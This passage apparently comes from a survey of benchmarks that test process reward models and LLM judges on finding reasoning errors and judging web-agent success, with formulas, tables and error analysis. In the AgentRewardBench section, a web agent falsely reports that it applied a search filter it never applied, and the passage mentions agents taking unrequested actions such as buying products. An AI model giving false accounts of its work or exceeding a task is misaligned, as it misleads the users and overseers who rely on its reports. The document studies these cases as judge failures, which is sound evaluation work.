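Other work has produced smaller gains by retraining existing PRMs. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B improved from 65.5 to 67.3 after training meant to stop it accepting wrong steps. Its score on circular logic rose by eight points, while its score on confident false statements fell by more than three.

In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) trained the same PRM on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where a planning program can grade every move exactly. That raised its score to 67.5. Adding the puzzles to Math-Shepherd's training data raised another PRM's score from 54.0 to 61.0.

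Pisano and Navigli exclude every model trained on PRM800K from their PRMBench comparison because PRMBench is built from that dataset. Such a model may have seen the original solution with its steps marked as correct, which could make the altered steps easier to spot. Not everyone applies this rule. Pala and colleagues report 65.0 for a PRM trained only on PRM800K, and GPRM's training includes hard cases from the dataset. But training on PRM800K doesn't guarantee a good score. Among the PRM800K-trained models that Song and colleagues tested, Llemma-PRM800k-7B got only 52.0.

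## MMLU-Pro-CoT: choosing answers in fourteen subjects

ProcessBench and PRMBench both depend on labels for individual steps, which are expensive to collect in subjects such as law or history. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this expense when testing math-trained PRMs in other subjects by checking whether their step scores help to pick the right answer from a batch of sampled solutions. Its evaluation set, MMLU-Pro-CoT-Eval, has a correct answer for each question but no step labels, so it tests the step scores only indirectly. Sun and colleagues call such tests indirect and inefficient, and attribute their use to the lack of labelled benchmarks outside mathematics.

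The questions come from *MMLU-Pro*, a multiple-choice collection that expanded the older MMLU benchmark's four options to ten. This lowers the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to about 10%. Zeng and colleagues drew 150 questions at random from each of 14 subjects and discarded about 40 duplicates. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,063 questions in the final set, with at least 130 in every subject. The open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 128 step-by-step solutions to each question, and the subject-by-subject results use 16 of them at a time.

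### Turning step scores into a vote

A PRM gives a solution with k steps the scores p₁, p₂, …, pₖ, each between 0 and 1. Zeng and colleagues compare three ways of reducing them to one number:

- **Minimum:** the lowest of the k scores
- **Last:** pₖ, the score of the final step
- **Average:** (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

The resulting number is the solution's weight in the vote.

One of the law questions that Lee and colleagues reprint from MMLU-Pro concerns a shopper who sees a display case about to fall on a stranger. She could help without risk to herself, and the question is whether the law requires her to. Option C says that seeing the danger creates a duty to act. The correct option is D, under which she has no such duty. Suppose a model writes five solutions, three of which choose C after misstating the law in their second step. With these invented step scores, the choice of rule decides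 the outcome:

| Solution | Answer | Step scores | Minimum | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | C | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | C | 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | D | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | D | 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **Total for C** | | | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| **Total for D** | | | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

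A plain vote returns C by three to two. Weighting by the minimum step score returns D, because one bad step is enough to give a solution a low weight. Weighting by the average or the last score still returns C. The good steps offset the bad one in the average, and the last score doesn't reflect the bad step unless the PRM also scores later steps lower because of it.

Zeng and colleagues used the minimum because it worked best overall with their own PRM. Lee and colleagues found much the same with PRMs they trained themselves. When those PRMs chose the best of 16 solutions from each of four small models, the average did 1.2 to 2.5 points worse than the minimum, while the product was within 0.3 points of it. A poor choice of rule can therefore lose more points than most math-trained PRMs gain outside mathematics.

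Two rules for combining step scores can have similar accuracy but choose different solutions. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) compared the product of a Qwen PRM's step scores with their geometric mean, which removes the penalty for having more steps by taking the k-th root of the product for a solution with k steps. On 500 MATH problems with 32 solutions each, the two rules picked different solutions for 216 problems, but the product got 372 answers right and the geometric mean got 369. A test that checks only final answers can therefore miss large differences in which reasoning a judge prefers.

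### Gains over a plain vote

The table shows the accuracy of a plain vote over 16 solutions and the points that two math-trained PRMs added to it through weighted voting with the minimum.

| Subject | Plain vote (%) | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Business | 61.34 | +0.87 | +1.68 |
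| Engineering | 51.67 | −0.60 | +1.46 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | −0.13 | +0.67 |
| Other | 55.53 | −0.06 | +0.54 |
| Economics | 62.00 | +0.33 | +0.53 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.27 | +0.33 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Health | 63.36 | +0.57 | +0.14 |
| **All except mathematics** | 56.61 | +0.40 | +0.71 |

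Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM is the PRM trained on PRM800K that averaged 56.5 on ProcessBench, not the later and stronger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The VersaPRM abstract attributes a 1.3-point gain in law to Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, but the paper's tables report that gain for Math-Shepherd.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that math-trained PRMs struggle to generalise to broader domains. The largest gains are in subjects that involve a lot of calculation, but these don't quite match their grouping, which places computer science near mathematics and business far from it. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM gained five times as much in business as in computer science, probably because many business questions have numerical answers.

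Three other math-trained PRMs in the comparison gained between 0.21 and 1.10 points outside mathematics. Zeng and colleagues trained the best of these themselves, using PRM800K and starting from a general Llama model. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM was trained on the same human labels but started from a model specialised in mathematics.

Best-of-N gave worse results than weighted voting. With best-of-N, the open math-trained PRMs failed to beat a plain vote in subjects either near mathematics or far from it. Best-of-N picks the top-scoring solution, so a single overrated solution can make the answer wrong, whereas in a weighted vote the other solutions can outweigh it.

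### How much of this could be luck

In a subject with 150 questions, each is worth 0.67 points, so Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM's gain amounts to about a third of a question in history, half a question in philosophy, and seven questions in mathematics. The gains can be fractions of a question because the published scores seem to be averages over several random draws of 16 solutions. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in which solutions are drawn, but not in which questions are in the set.

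A single accuracy near 50% on 150 questions has a margin of error of about eight points. The margin for a gain is smaller because both votes use the same questions and solutions, so only questions that exactly one vote gets right affect the difference. If the weighted vote corrects b of n answers and makes c correct answers wrong, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is roughly √(b + c)/n. If the outcome changes on 10 of 150 questions, the standard error is 2.1 points and the margin of error is about four points.

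On that assumption, the gain of 4.80 in mathematics is only just distinguishable from zero, and the gain of 2.94 in physics is not. The results for history and philosophy are compatible with anything from a modest loss to a gain of about four points. Rankings of subjects by gain are therefore mostly noise.

Pooling the 1,913 questions outside mathematics reduces the standard error to 0.6 points if outcomes change at the same rate. The gain of 0.71 is then compatible with no benefit, but not with an average benefit close to 4.80. The published gain is also slightly lower than the average of the subject rows weighted by number of questions, which is about 0.9. Separate random draws might explain the difference. All five math-trained PRMs gained something outside mathematics, but they judged the same questions, so their results aren't independent.

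### What a small gain can mean

A capable judge can add as little to a vote as one that guesses, for several reasons.

A judge cannot select an answer that no sample contains. Lee and colleagues found that at least one of 16 solutions had the right answer for 86% of the questions, while a plain majority vote was right on 57%, so a perfect judge could gain at most 29 points. Some of the right answers in the samples are probably lucky, since 16 random guesses among ten options would include the right one 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). The test penalises a judge for marking down these lucky solutions.

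VersaPRM, which Zeng and colleagues trained further on all 14 subjects, still gained 3.68 points outside mathematics on the same questions. A shortage of right answers therefore can't fully explain the small average gain of the math-trained PRMs. It may explain the results in particular subjects, such as history, where VersaPRM gained only 1.47 points.

A weighted vote also depends on the size of the majority. If ten solutions give a wrong answer and four give the right one, the four need scores averaging more than 2.5 times as high to win. A judge that gave the right solutions 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.8 would lose, even though it ranked every right solution above every wrong one. This is a concern with PRMs that pass most steps, as many did on PRMBench. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so the poor Best-of-N results suggest that bunched scores aren't the whole explanation. But those results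 don't show that the PRMs were guessing, since a random pick is right only about 50% of the time, against 57% for the vote.

Finally, the plain vote may already provide most of the benefit a judge could add. Zheng and colleagues used their medical PRM, the top scorer on MedPRMBench, to weight votes over 64 solutions to medical exam questions, again taking the minimum step score. Across three solution-writing models and two question sets, the weighted vote scored 0.24 to 1.10 points higher than the plain vote. These gains are about as small as those of math-trained PRMs outside mathematics, even though this PRM is good at finding errors in medical solutions.

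The gain also depends on which model writes the solutions. One type of PRM that Lee and colleagues trained beat the plain vote by 12.0 points when choosing among solutions from SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, but by only 0.6 points with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The plain vote was already right 72% of the time with the Llama model, and the remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot. The solutions behind the table above came from an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, so the figures could be different with a current one.

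### Whether a large gain shows skill at judging steps

Lee and colleagues repeated the test with newer judges, using the same questions and sampled solutions. They trained four kinds of judge on questions from all 14 subjects and used Best-of-N with 16 solutions. Two kinds output only scores, while the other two write a critique before scoring.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 57.16 |
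| PRM, scores only | 65.55 |
| ORM, scores only | 65.38 |
| PRM with written critique | 64.26 |
| ORM with written critique | 70.02 |

The rerun included no judge trained only on mathematics, so it doesn't update the earlier subject-by-subject figures. It shows that a judge can do well on this test without scoring steps. The scores-only ORM matched the corresponding PRM, and the ORM that writes critiques beat all the others. In the same study, scores-only PRMs were better than the equivalent ORMs at choosing solutions to mathematics problems, so this advantage of scoring steps didn't carry over to the wider set of subjects.

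A judge might also gain from superficial features such as solution length. Lee and colleagues found that plain voting becomes less accurate as solutions get longer. If longer solutions to the same question are also more often wrong, a judge could improve the vote by preferring short ones. Taking the minimum step score favours short solutions, since every extra step is another chance of a low score. *CoLD* (2025) provides some evidence that length distorts PRM scores outside mathematics. Correcting VersaPRM for length improved accuracy in six MMLU-Pro subjects, including biology and philosophy. The corrected PRM also chose shorter solutions, so the original seems to have favoured longer ones, which would have reduced its gains.

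LSR-Ben, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, uses human step labels to check judges more directly. Its science questions also come from MMLU-Pro, but judges have to find the first wrong step. In biology, VersaPRM did better than Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM both at finding errors (44.3 against 17.1) and in voting (a gain of 4.62 points against 0.31). In chemistry, VersaPRM again gained more in voting (7.46 points against 2.00) but scored lower at finding errors (22.4 against 27.3). With about 390 chemistry solutions, the five-point deficit could be chance, but VersaPRM's large advantage in voting clearly didn't carry over to finding errors.

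Answer selection gets harder when a step's correctness depends on outside evidence. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) studied questions that a model answers by searching Wikipedia several times, and found that existing PRMs did no better than a majority vote. They attribute this to the PRMs checking whether a step is logical but not whether the retrieved passages support it.

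## MR-Ben and BIG-Bench Mistake: locating errors in science, medicine, logic and code

BIG-Bench Mistake and MR-Ben include step labels for solutions to problems outside mathematics, so they test directly whether a judge can find errors in these solutions. As in ProcessBench, the judge names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. BIG-Bench Mistake uses puzzles whose errors anyone could spot, while many MR-Ben questions need specialist knowledge.

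### BIG-Bench Mistake

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 chain-of-thought traces that Google's PaLM 2 generated for five tasks. The table compares GPT-4's accuracy with two blind baselines.

| Task | What PaLM 2 had to do | Traces | Average steps | Uniform guess (%) | Always "no mistake" (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
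| Word sorting | Put words in alphabetical order | 300 | 11.7 | 8 | 11 | 44.3 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Follow who holds what through a series of swaps | 300 | 5.4 | 16 | 13 | 65.3 |
| Logical deduction | Work out an order from clues | 300 | 8.3 | 11 | 2 | 67.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Evaluate a long expression | 300 | 5.0 | 17 | 21 | 42.7 |
| Dyck languages | Close nested brackets in the right order | 986 | 24.5 | 4 | 8 | 44.3 |

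The baselines for the bracket task are approximate, because GPT-4 judged only a sample of 300 traces.

In one trace, PaLM 2 sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step leaves out "hypochlorite", so that step is the first error, even though the final answer has all four words in the right order. For the first four tasks, at least three annotators checked each trace, stopping at the first wrong step, and the majority answer was used. The annotators had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly. For the bracket task, a program compared each step with the correct one.

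GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, averaging 52.9% when it judged each step in a separate query. It averaged 39.8% when it read the whole trace and named the mistaken step in one reply. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 10.4% with the single-reply method, about what a judge would get by always answering "no mistake". It located no errors in three of the five tasks.

Querying a judge separately about each step finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. On the bracket task, GPT-4 located 7% of the errors when it judged the whole trace in a single reply, 41% when it gave a separate verdict on each step, and 44% when it also reasoned before each verdict. The share of error-free traces it passed fell from 98% to 79% and then to 14%. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra query adds another chance of a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps would pass 77% of error-free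 traces with five steps but only 29% of those with 24.

Fixing an error was easier than finding it. When the team told PaLM 2 which step was wrong and had it continue from there, it corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected between 5% and 22%. In simulations of most tasks, a judge had to locate errors with about 60–70% accuracy for the method to fix more wrong answers than it spoiled right ones, and none of the models averaged that high.

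In an early test of whether such training transfers, the team also trained a small judge on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth, holding out each task in turn. The judge beat the much larger PaLM 2 model, which had seen only three examples, by 4 to 23 points on four of the five tasks. But it scored 6% on logical deduction, below a uniform guess, and 26% on arithmetic, only five points above the constant-answer baseline.

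### What MR-Ben contains

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,975 solutions in biology, physics, mathematics, chemistry, medicine, logic and programming. The largest subject is logic, with 1,441 solutions, and the smallest is programming, with 238. Most of the questions come from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral-Medium wrote the solutions in early 2024.

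An annotation company recruited and trained MR-Ben's labellers, who all had at least a bachelor's degree. Two of them labelled each solution, and a quality controller settled any disagreement about whether the solution was correct or where its first error was. Other annotators then reviewed every problem. The share of flawed solutions ranges from 40% in biology to 84% in mathematics.

A judge has to find the first wrong step, explain the error and correct it. The annotators wrote a reference explanation and correction for each error. The published score covers the judge's verdict on the whole solution, the location of the first wrong step and the explanation, but does not include a separate mark for the correction.

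### How the MR-Score works

The score has three parts:

MR-Score = 0.2 × max(0, MCC) + 0.3 × location accuracy + 0.5 × explanation accuracy

The weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 are inferred from the published results, which they reproduce closely. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well the judge separates flawed solutions from flawless ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

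Here TP is the number of flawed solutions the judge flags, and FN is the number it passes. TN is the number of flawless solutions it passes, and FP is the number it flags. An MCC of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. Location accuracy is the share of flawed solutions for which the judge names the right step. Explanation accuracy is the share for which it also gives the right reason.

Suppose a judge grades 60 flawed and 40 flawless solutions. It flags 42 of the flawed ones and 8 of the flawless ones, so its MCC is (42 × 32 − 8 × 18) / √(50 × 60 × 40 × 50), or 0.49. It names the right step in 30 of the flawed solutions and explains the error correctly in 24 of those. Its MR-Score is 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.448, or 44.8 out of 100. Under ProcessBench's rule, the same judge would score 61.5, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions (50%) and flawless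 ones (80%), so the two benchmarks' scores aren't comparable.

A judge that guessed uniformly at random and gave no explanations would get an MR-Score of about 5, entirely from locating some errors by chance. Grading explanations by hand would have been too expensive, so GPT-4-Turbo graded them by comparing them with the annotators' reasons. Its grades matched the team's own on 92 of 100 samples.

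The scoring method comes from *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark of grade-school mathematics. On that benchmark, models with similar scores at solving problems could differ by more than 20 points at grading solutions.

### Results by subject

These are MR-Scores from 2024, with each model's worst subject in bold.

| Judge | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Medicine | Logic | Code | Average |
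|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 69.8 | 62.2 | 60.6 | 54.1 | 54.3 | **46.1** | 65.1 | 58.9 |
| o1-mini | 68.5 | 56.0 | 55.2 | 45.8 | 45.9 | **30.7** | 55.1 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 45.5 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 47.9 | **31.9** | 56.5 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 44.3 | 42.8 | 44.0 | 44.7 | 38.8 | **34.1** | 53.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2-72B | 38.0 | 36.7 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 28.3 | **25.6** | 31.3 | 33.3 |
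| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | **1.7** | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Logic was the worst subject for all six models, and medicine was the second worst for GPT-4-Turbo and Qwen2-72B. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing. The high scores in code are more impressive than they look, because each line counts as a step and the programs average 32.5 lines, so a uniform guess would find the error only about 3% of the time. But only about 164 of the programs contain an error, so the code scores are also the least precise.

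o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, scored 26 points above GPT-4o in mathematics. It had smaller leads in physics and chemistry, and was slightly behind in the other four subjects. Its advantage at checking mathematics therefore carried over only to subjects that involve a lot of calculation.

### Right step, wrong reason

A judge can name the right step by luck or for the wrong reason. Zeng and colleagues' results show how often this happened, averaged over the seven subjects.

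| Judge | Errors located (%) | Errors located and explained (%) | Share of located errors explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 41.6 | 38.0 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 76 |
| Llama-3-70B | 16.9 | 12.7 | 76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.8 | 7.4 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 20.1 | 5.4 | 27 |

The strongest judge in the table could usually explain the errors it located, but weak judges often could not. DeepSeek-Coder-7B located more errors than Llama-3-70B but explained fewer than half as many, and its location accuracy is about what a judge could get by always naming the same early step. Zeng and colleagues say that the ranking of models stays fairly stable across the parts of the score, but this pair is an exception. A benchmark that checks only location would wrongly rank DeepSeek-Coder-7B above Llama-3-70B.

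GPT-4-Turbo explained 92% of the errors it located in logic and 87% of those in mathematics, so its low score in logic comes from failing to find errors rather than failing to explain them. GPT-4-Turbo also graded the explanations and might have favoured its own. Two other models graded a sample of explanations and accepted similar numbers in every subject except code, where GPT-4-Turbo was the strictest of the three.

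Some judges missed errors because they tended to treat solutions as correct. On a sample of flawed solutions, Llama-3-70B located 14.5% of the errors, and 34.6% when told in the prompt that the solution was wrong. The same hint raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy only from 40.9% to 41.6%.

Few later benchmarks check explanations. On MedPRMBench, for example, Zheng and colleagues prompted critic models to return only a plus or minus for each step, so the scores don't show whether the models' judgments rested on correct reasoning.

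### PRMs with and without planning data

PRMs output only scores, so they cannot explain or correct an error. To test them on MR-Ben, Pisano and Navigli kept only the task of locating the first error and scored it with ProcessBench's harmonic mean. They report results for every subject except code.

Their aim was to find out whether training on planning puzzles would help math-trained PRMs in other subjects. They wrote the puzzles in a formal language called PDDL, which defines the legal moves and the goal. From each position, a program sampled random moves, graded them, and turned them into sentences using templates. It then made the best move and repeated the process until it reached the goal. The grades were:

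- **0** for an impossible move, such as placing a large disk on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi
- **0.25** for a move that makes the goal unreachable
- **0.5** for a move that forces the player to return to an earlier position
- **0.75** for a valid move that isn't part of a shortest solution
- **1** for a move that is part of one

The resulting dataset, PDDL2PRM, has 984,974 graded steps from 14,714 problems of 11 kinds. Pisano and Navigli trained PRMs on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd alone, then on an equal mix of that data and planning data. They also further trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on the planning data. Each cell shows the score without planning data, then with it.

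| PRM | Mathematics | Biology | Physics | Medicine | Chemistry | Logic | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd data, Qwen base | 25.8 → 43.2 | 2.8 → 13.3 | 8.3 → 33.6 | 2.1 → 9.0 | 9.4 → 20.6 | 0.6 → 15.6 | 4.6 → 18.4 |
| PRM800K, Qwen base | 47.5 → 53.6 | 21.9 → 27.1 | 40.0 → 45.0 | 23.9 → 30.0 | 29.7 → 37.6 | 22.4 → 27.6 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| PRM800K, Llama base | 39.3 → 44.4 | 25.0 → 36.6 | 30.7 → 42.1 | 24.0 → 35.5 | 27.3 → 36.4 | 22.4 → 28.1 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
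| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.5 → 56.1 | 22.8 → 29.6 | 36.4 → 36.2 | 23.5 → 26.7 | 39.5 → 42.7 | 19.0 → 24.0 | 28.2 → 31.8 |

Without planning data, every PRM did much worse outside mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, for example, fell from 55.5 to an average of 28.2. This drop is better evidence of poor transfer than a comparison between two benchmarks, because the same three models wrote the solutions in every subject and most of the questions come from the same source.

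Solutions in the five other subjects average between five and six steps, so a uniform guess would score about 16. A blind judge that favoured one early step could reach 19 to 22 if a fifth to a quarter of the first errors were at that step. Many baseline scores in biology, medicine and logic are close to this range.

A score in the blind range can still reflect some skill. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passed 86% of the flawless biology solutions and located 13% of the errors. A blind judge that flagged as few solutions would locate only about 3%, so this PRM recognises some errors in biology but misses most of them. In logic, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd gave almost the same answer every time, passing 99.5% of the flawless solutions and locating 0.3% of the errors. Skywork-PRM-7B had the opposite bias, passing only 9% of the flawless logic solutions, and scored 13.1.

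The original PRM trained on PRM800K, which counts neutral steps as correct, scored 17.7 in biology on MR-Ben, close to its 17.1 on LSR-Ben. Sun and colleagues also label the type of each error in LSR-Ben, separating gaps in knowledge from statements that contradict the problem, such as placing a character in London when the problem says New York. A judge could catch such contradictions by reading carefully, but would need to know the subject to catch gaps in knowledge.

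Adding planning data raised the average outside mathematics by 3.6 to 13.8 points. The weakest PRM gained the most but still only reached the blind range. Part of the improvement may come from flagging steps more often, which the harmonic mean can reward. In medicine, the share of errors that the Llama-based PRM located rose from 14% to 25%, but the share of flawless solutions it passed fell from 84% to 62%. In logic, the first share rose by six points and the second fell by 18, so extra flagging alone could explain most of that gain.

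The mixed training sets were also twice as large, so some of the benefit could come from the additional training. A PRM trained only on planning data did not do well, averaging 12.8 outside mathematics. Pisano and Navigli suggest that checking whether each move is allowed teaches a PRM to notice invalid assumptions.

Pisano and Navigli tested a simpler change that helped one PRM about as much. They kept PRM800K's neutral label as a middle grade instead of counting neutral steps as correct. This raised the Qwen-based PRM's average outside mathematics from 21.4 to 27.6, but the Llama-based PRM's average by only 0.6 points.

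### Error detection by current models

The general models in the MR-Ben results are more than two years old. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested twelve newer ones on medical physics calculations, including whether they could catch errors planted in a colleague's work. Five caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms in at most 4% of cases. The task is easier than MR-Ben's in some ways, because most of the errors were large and the models did not have to name the first wrong step.

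A follow-up test used a subtler error, a missing correction for distance from the radiation source. Three of the top five models caught it in every worksheet, while three weaker ones mostly missed it. Several of the weaker models raised more false alarms when they saw only the colleague's result, and they justified these with wrong corrections.

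## AgentRewardBench: judging whether a web agent succeeded

AgentRewardBench tests judges on whole trajectories, not single steps. A judge reads a web agent's complete attempt at a task and answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. Lù and Kazemnejad compare the judge's answers with those of human experts.

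These verdicts matter for step-level judging because developers usually define the value of a step by the outcome it leads to, as in Math-Shepherd. On many websites no program can check the outcome, so a judge has to, and its mistakes carry over into the step labels. The benchmark doesn't show whether a judge can find the action that caused a failure, since a judge could classify every attempt correctly without being able to do that.

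### What the benchmark contains

The 1,302 trajectories come from four agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. The agents attempted 351 tasks from five web benchmarks, but Llama 3.3 was not run on VisualWebArena because it can't read images. Judges are scored on 1,106 of the trajectories, and the rest are for development. The counts and success rates below are calculated from the published percentages.

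| Benchmark | Tasks | Test attempts | Succeeded, according to experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Everyday tasks on self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and a map | 310 | 38 |
| VisualWebArena | Tasks that depend on images, such as buying the TV with the widest bezel | 276 | 29 |
| AssistantBench | Research on the live web | 108 | 7 |
| WorkArena | Basic office tasks on the workplace platform ServiceNow | 64 | 58 |
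| WorkArena++ | Longer tasks on the same platform | 348 | 15 |
| **All** | | 1,106 | 27 |

Six experts who do research on web agents answered the three questions after reviewing the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning. They settled disagreements by discussion. On one subset, a second annotator gave the same success label 89.3% of the time.

### What each judge sees

The judges work from condensed versions of a trajectory. Agent Eval Refine, a judge from earlier work, reads the agent's thoughts and actions together with the last screenshot or a written caption of it. NNetNav, also from earlier work, reads a summary of how the page changed after each action. It rates the attempt from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as success.

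Lù and Kazemnejad added a simpler judge that uses a single prompt. The prompt contains the goal, every action with the agent's reasoning and the page address, and either a screenshot or an accessibility tree of the final page. An accessibility tree is a text outline of the page's buttons, links and other elements.

The final view made little difference to precision. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, precision on success was 64.5% with the screenshot, 61.5% with the accessibility tree, 62.1% with both and 60.7% with neither. Recall fell more, from 86.1% with the tree and 78.3% with the screenshot to 73.9% with neither. Even so, the judge got most of what it needed from the agent's actions and the agent's own account of them.

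### Why precision is the main score

Precision here is the share of accepted attempts that experts also counted as successes. Lù and Kazemnejad chose it because developers train agents on the attempts a judge accepts. For instance, *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps a trajectory for training only if a judge based on theirs answers "Successful". Accepting a failed attempt teaches the agent bad behaviour, while rejecting a successful one only wastes an example. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about deployment, where a false pass can lead to the release of a broken agent and a false fail leads to a retry.

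A judge's precision, like the blind level, rises with the agents' success rate. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, r is the judge's recall and f is the share of failed attempts it accepts, then:

precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s))

Given the accessibility tree, GPT-4o accepted 83.1% of the successful attempts and about 13% of the failed ones. Since 27% of attempts succeeded, its precision was 69.8%. The same acceptance rates would give a precision of about 90% for agents that succeed 60% of the time, and about 41% for agents that succeed 10% of the time.

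### How the judges did

The table shows results on the success question for selected judges, with the benchmarks' own rule-based evaluators for comparison.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8 | 83.1 | 75.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4 | 76.3 | 72.7 |
| Agent Eval Refine, caption | 67.7 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3 | 89.8 | 75.0 |
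| GPT-4o mini, accessibility tree | 61.5 | 86.1 | 71.7 |
| NNetNav | 52.5 | 82.4 | 64.1 |
| Rule-based evaluators | 83.8 | 55.9 | 67.1 |
| Accepting every attempt | 26.7 | 100 | 42.1 |

Every judge did far better than accepting every attempt would have, but none reached 70% precision, meaning that at least three in ten of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. GPT-4o accepted about 350 attempts, so its precision has a margin of error of about five points, which is too wide to tell whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more precise.

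An error rate of this size could badly corrupt step labels. Suppose a developer uses Math-Shepherd's method to label web actions, running the agent eight times from each point and labeling the action good if a judge accepts any of the runs. If all eight runs fail and the judge has a 13% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the action is labeled good 67% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge's mistakes on the same task aren't independent.

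The judges performed very unevenly on the other two questions. Each cell in the last three columns gives precision, then recall, for the judge with the accessibility tree.

| Question | Attempts where the answer is yes (%) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 6.5 | 7.2 / 70.8 | 7.7 / 91.7 | 14.0 / 34.7 |
| Loops | 52.8 | 78.6 / 46.4 | 80.4 / 96.9 | 82.8 / 94.9 |

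Detecting side effects comes closest to step-level judging, since a single unnecessary action, such as buying a product the user didn't ask for, can cause one. GPT-4o mini's precision of 7.2% is barely above the 6.5% that random flagging would achieve. It flagged about 64% of all attempts, and GPT-4o flagged more than three quarters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged fewer, but missed about two thirds of the real cases. Loops are much easier to detect, probably because repeated actions are visible in the list of steps.

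### Two judge errors

In one VisualWebArena task, a user asks the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon-style character on the box. The agent finds the right product, Cocoa Puffs, and adds it to the cart, but stops without buying it. It correctly tells the user that it has found the cereal. The judge marks the attempt as successful and states that the agent "successfully identified and purchased" it.

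In a WorkArena++ task, the user wants a search filter that includes a particular ID. The agent tries several times without success, then writes in its reasoning that it has applied the filter. The judge repeats this claim and marks the attempt as successful, although no filter is in place.

Only the second error comes from believing a false report, and a judge could avoid it by checking the agent's claim against the final page. In the cereal case, the agent never claimed to have bought anything, so distrusting its account wouldn't have helped. The judge needed to notice that the instruction said "buy" and check whether the order had been placed. A step-level judge would also find this case hard, because every action the agent took may be correct and the fault is that it never checked out. Judges had similar trouble with missing premises in PRMBench.

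### Rule-based evaluators compared with experts

Each of the five benchmarks comes with rule-based evaluators, programs that check things like the text of an answer, the final web address or a database record. Their precision of 83.8% was higher than any judge's, but they accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that experts considered successful. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. When an agent replied with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, the program marked it as a failure because it accepted only the park's name.

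These errors didn't affect all agents equally, as the overall success rates show.

| Agent | Experts (%) | GPT-4o as judge (%) | Rule-based evaluators (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0 | 38.0 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3 | 35.3 | 16.3 |
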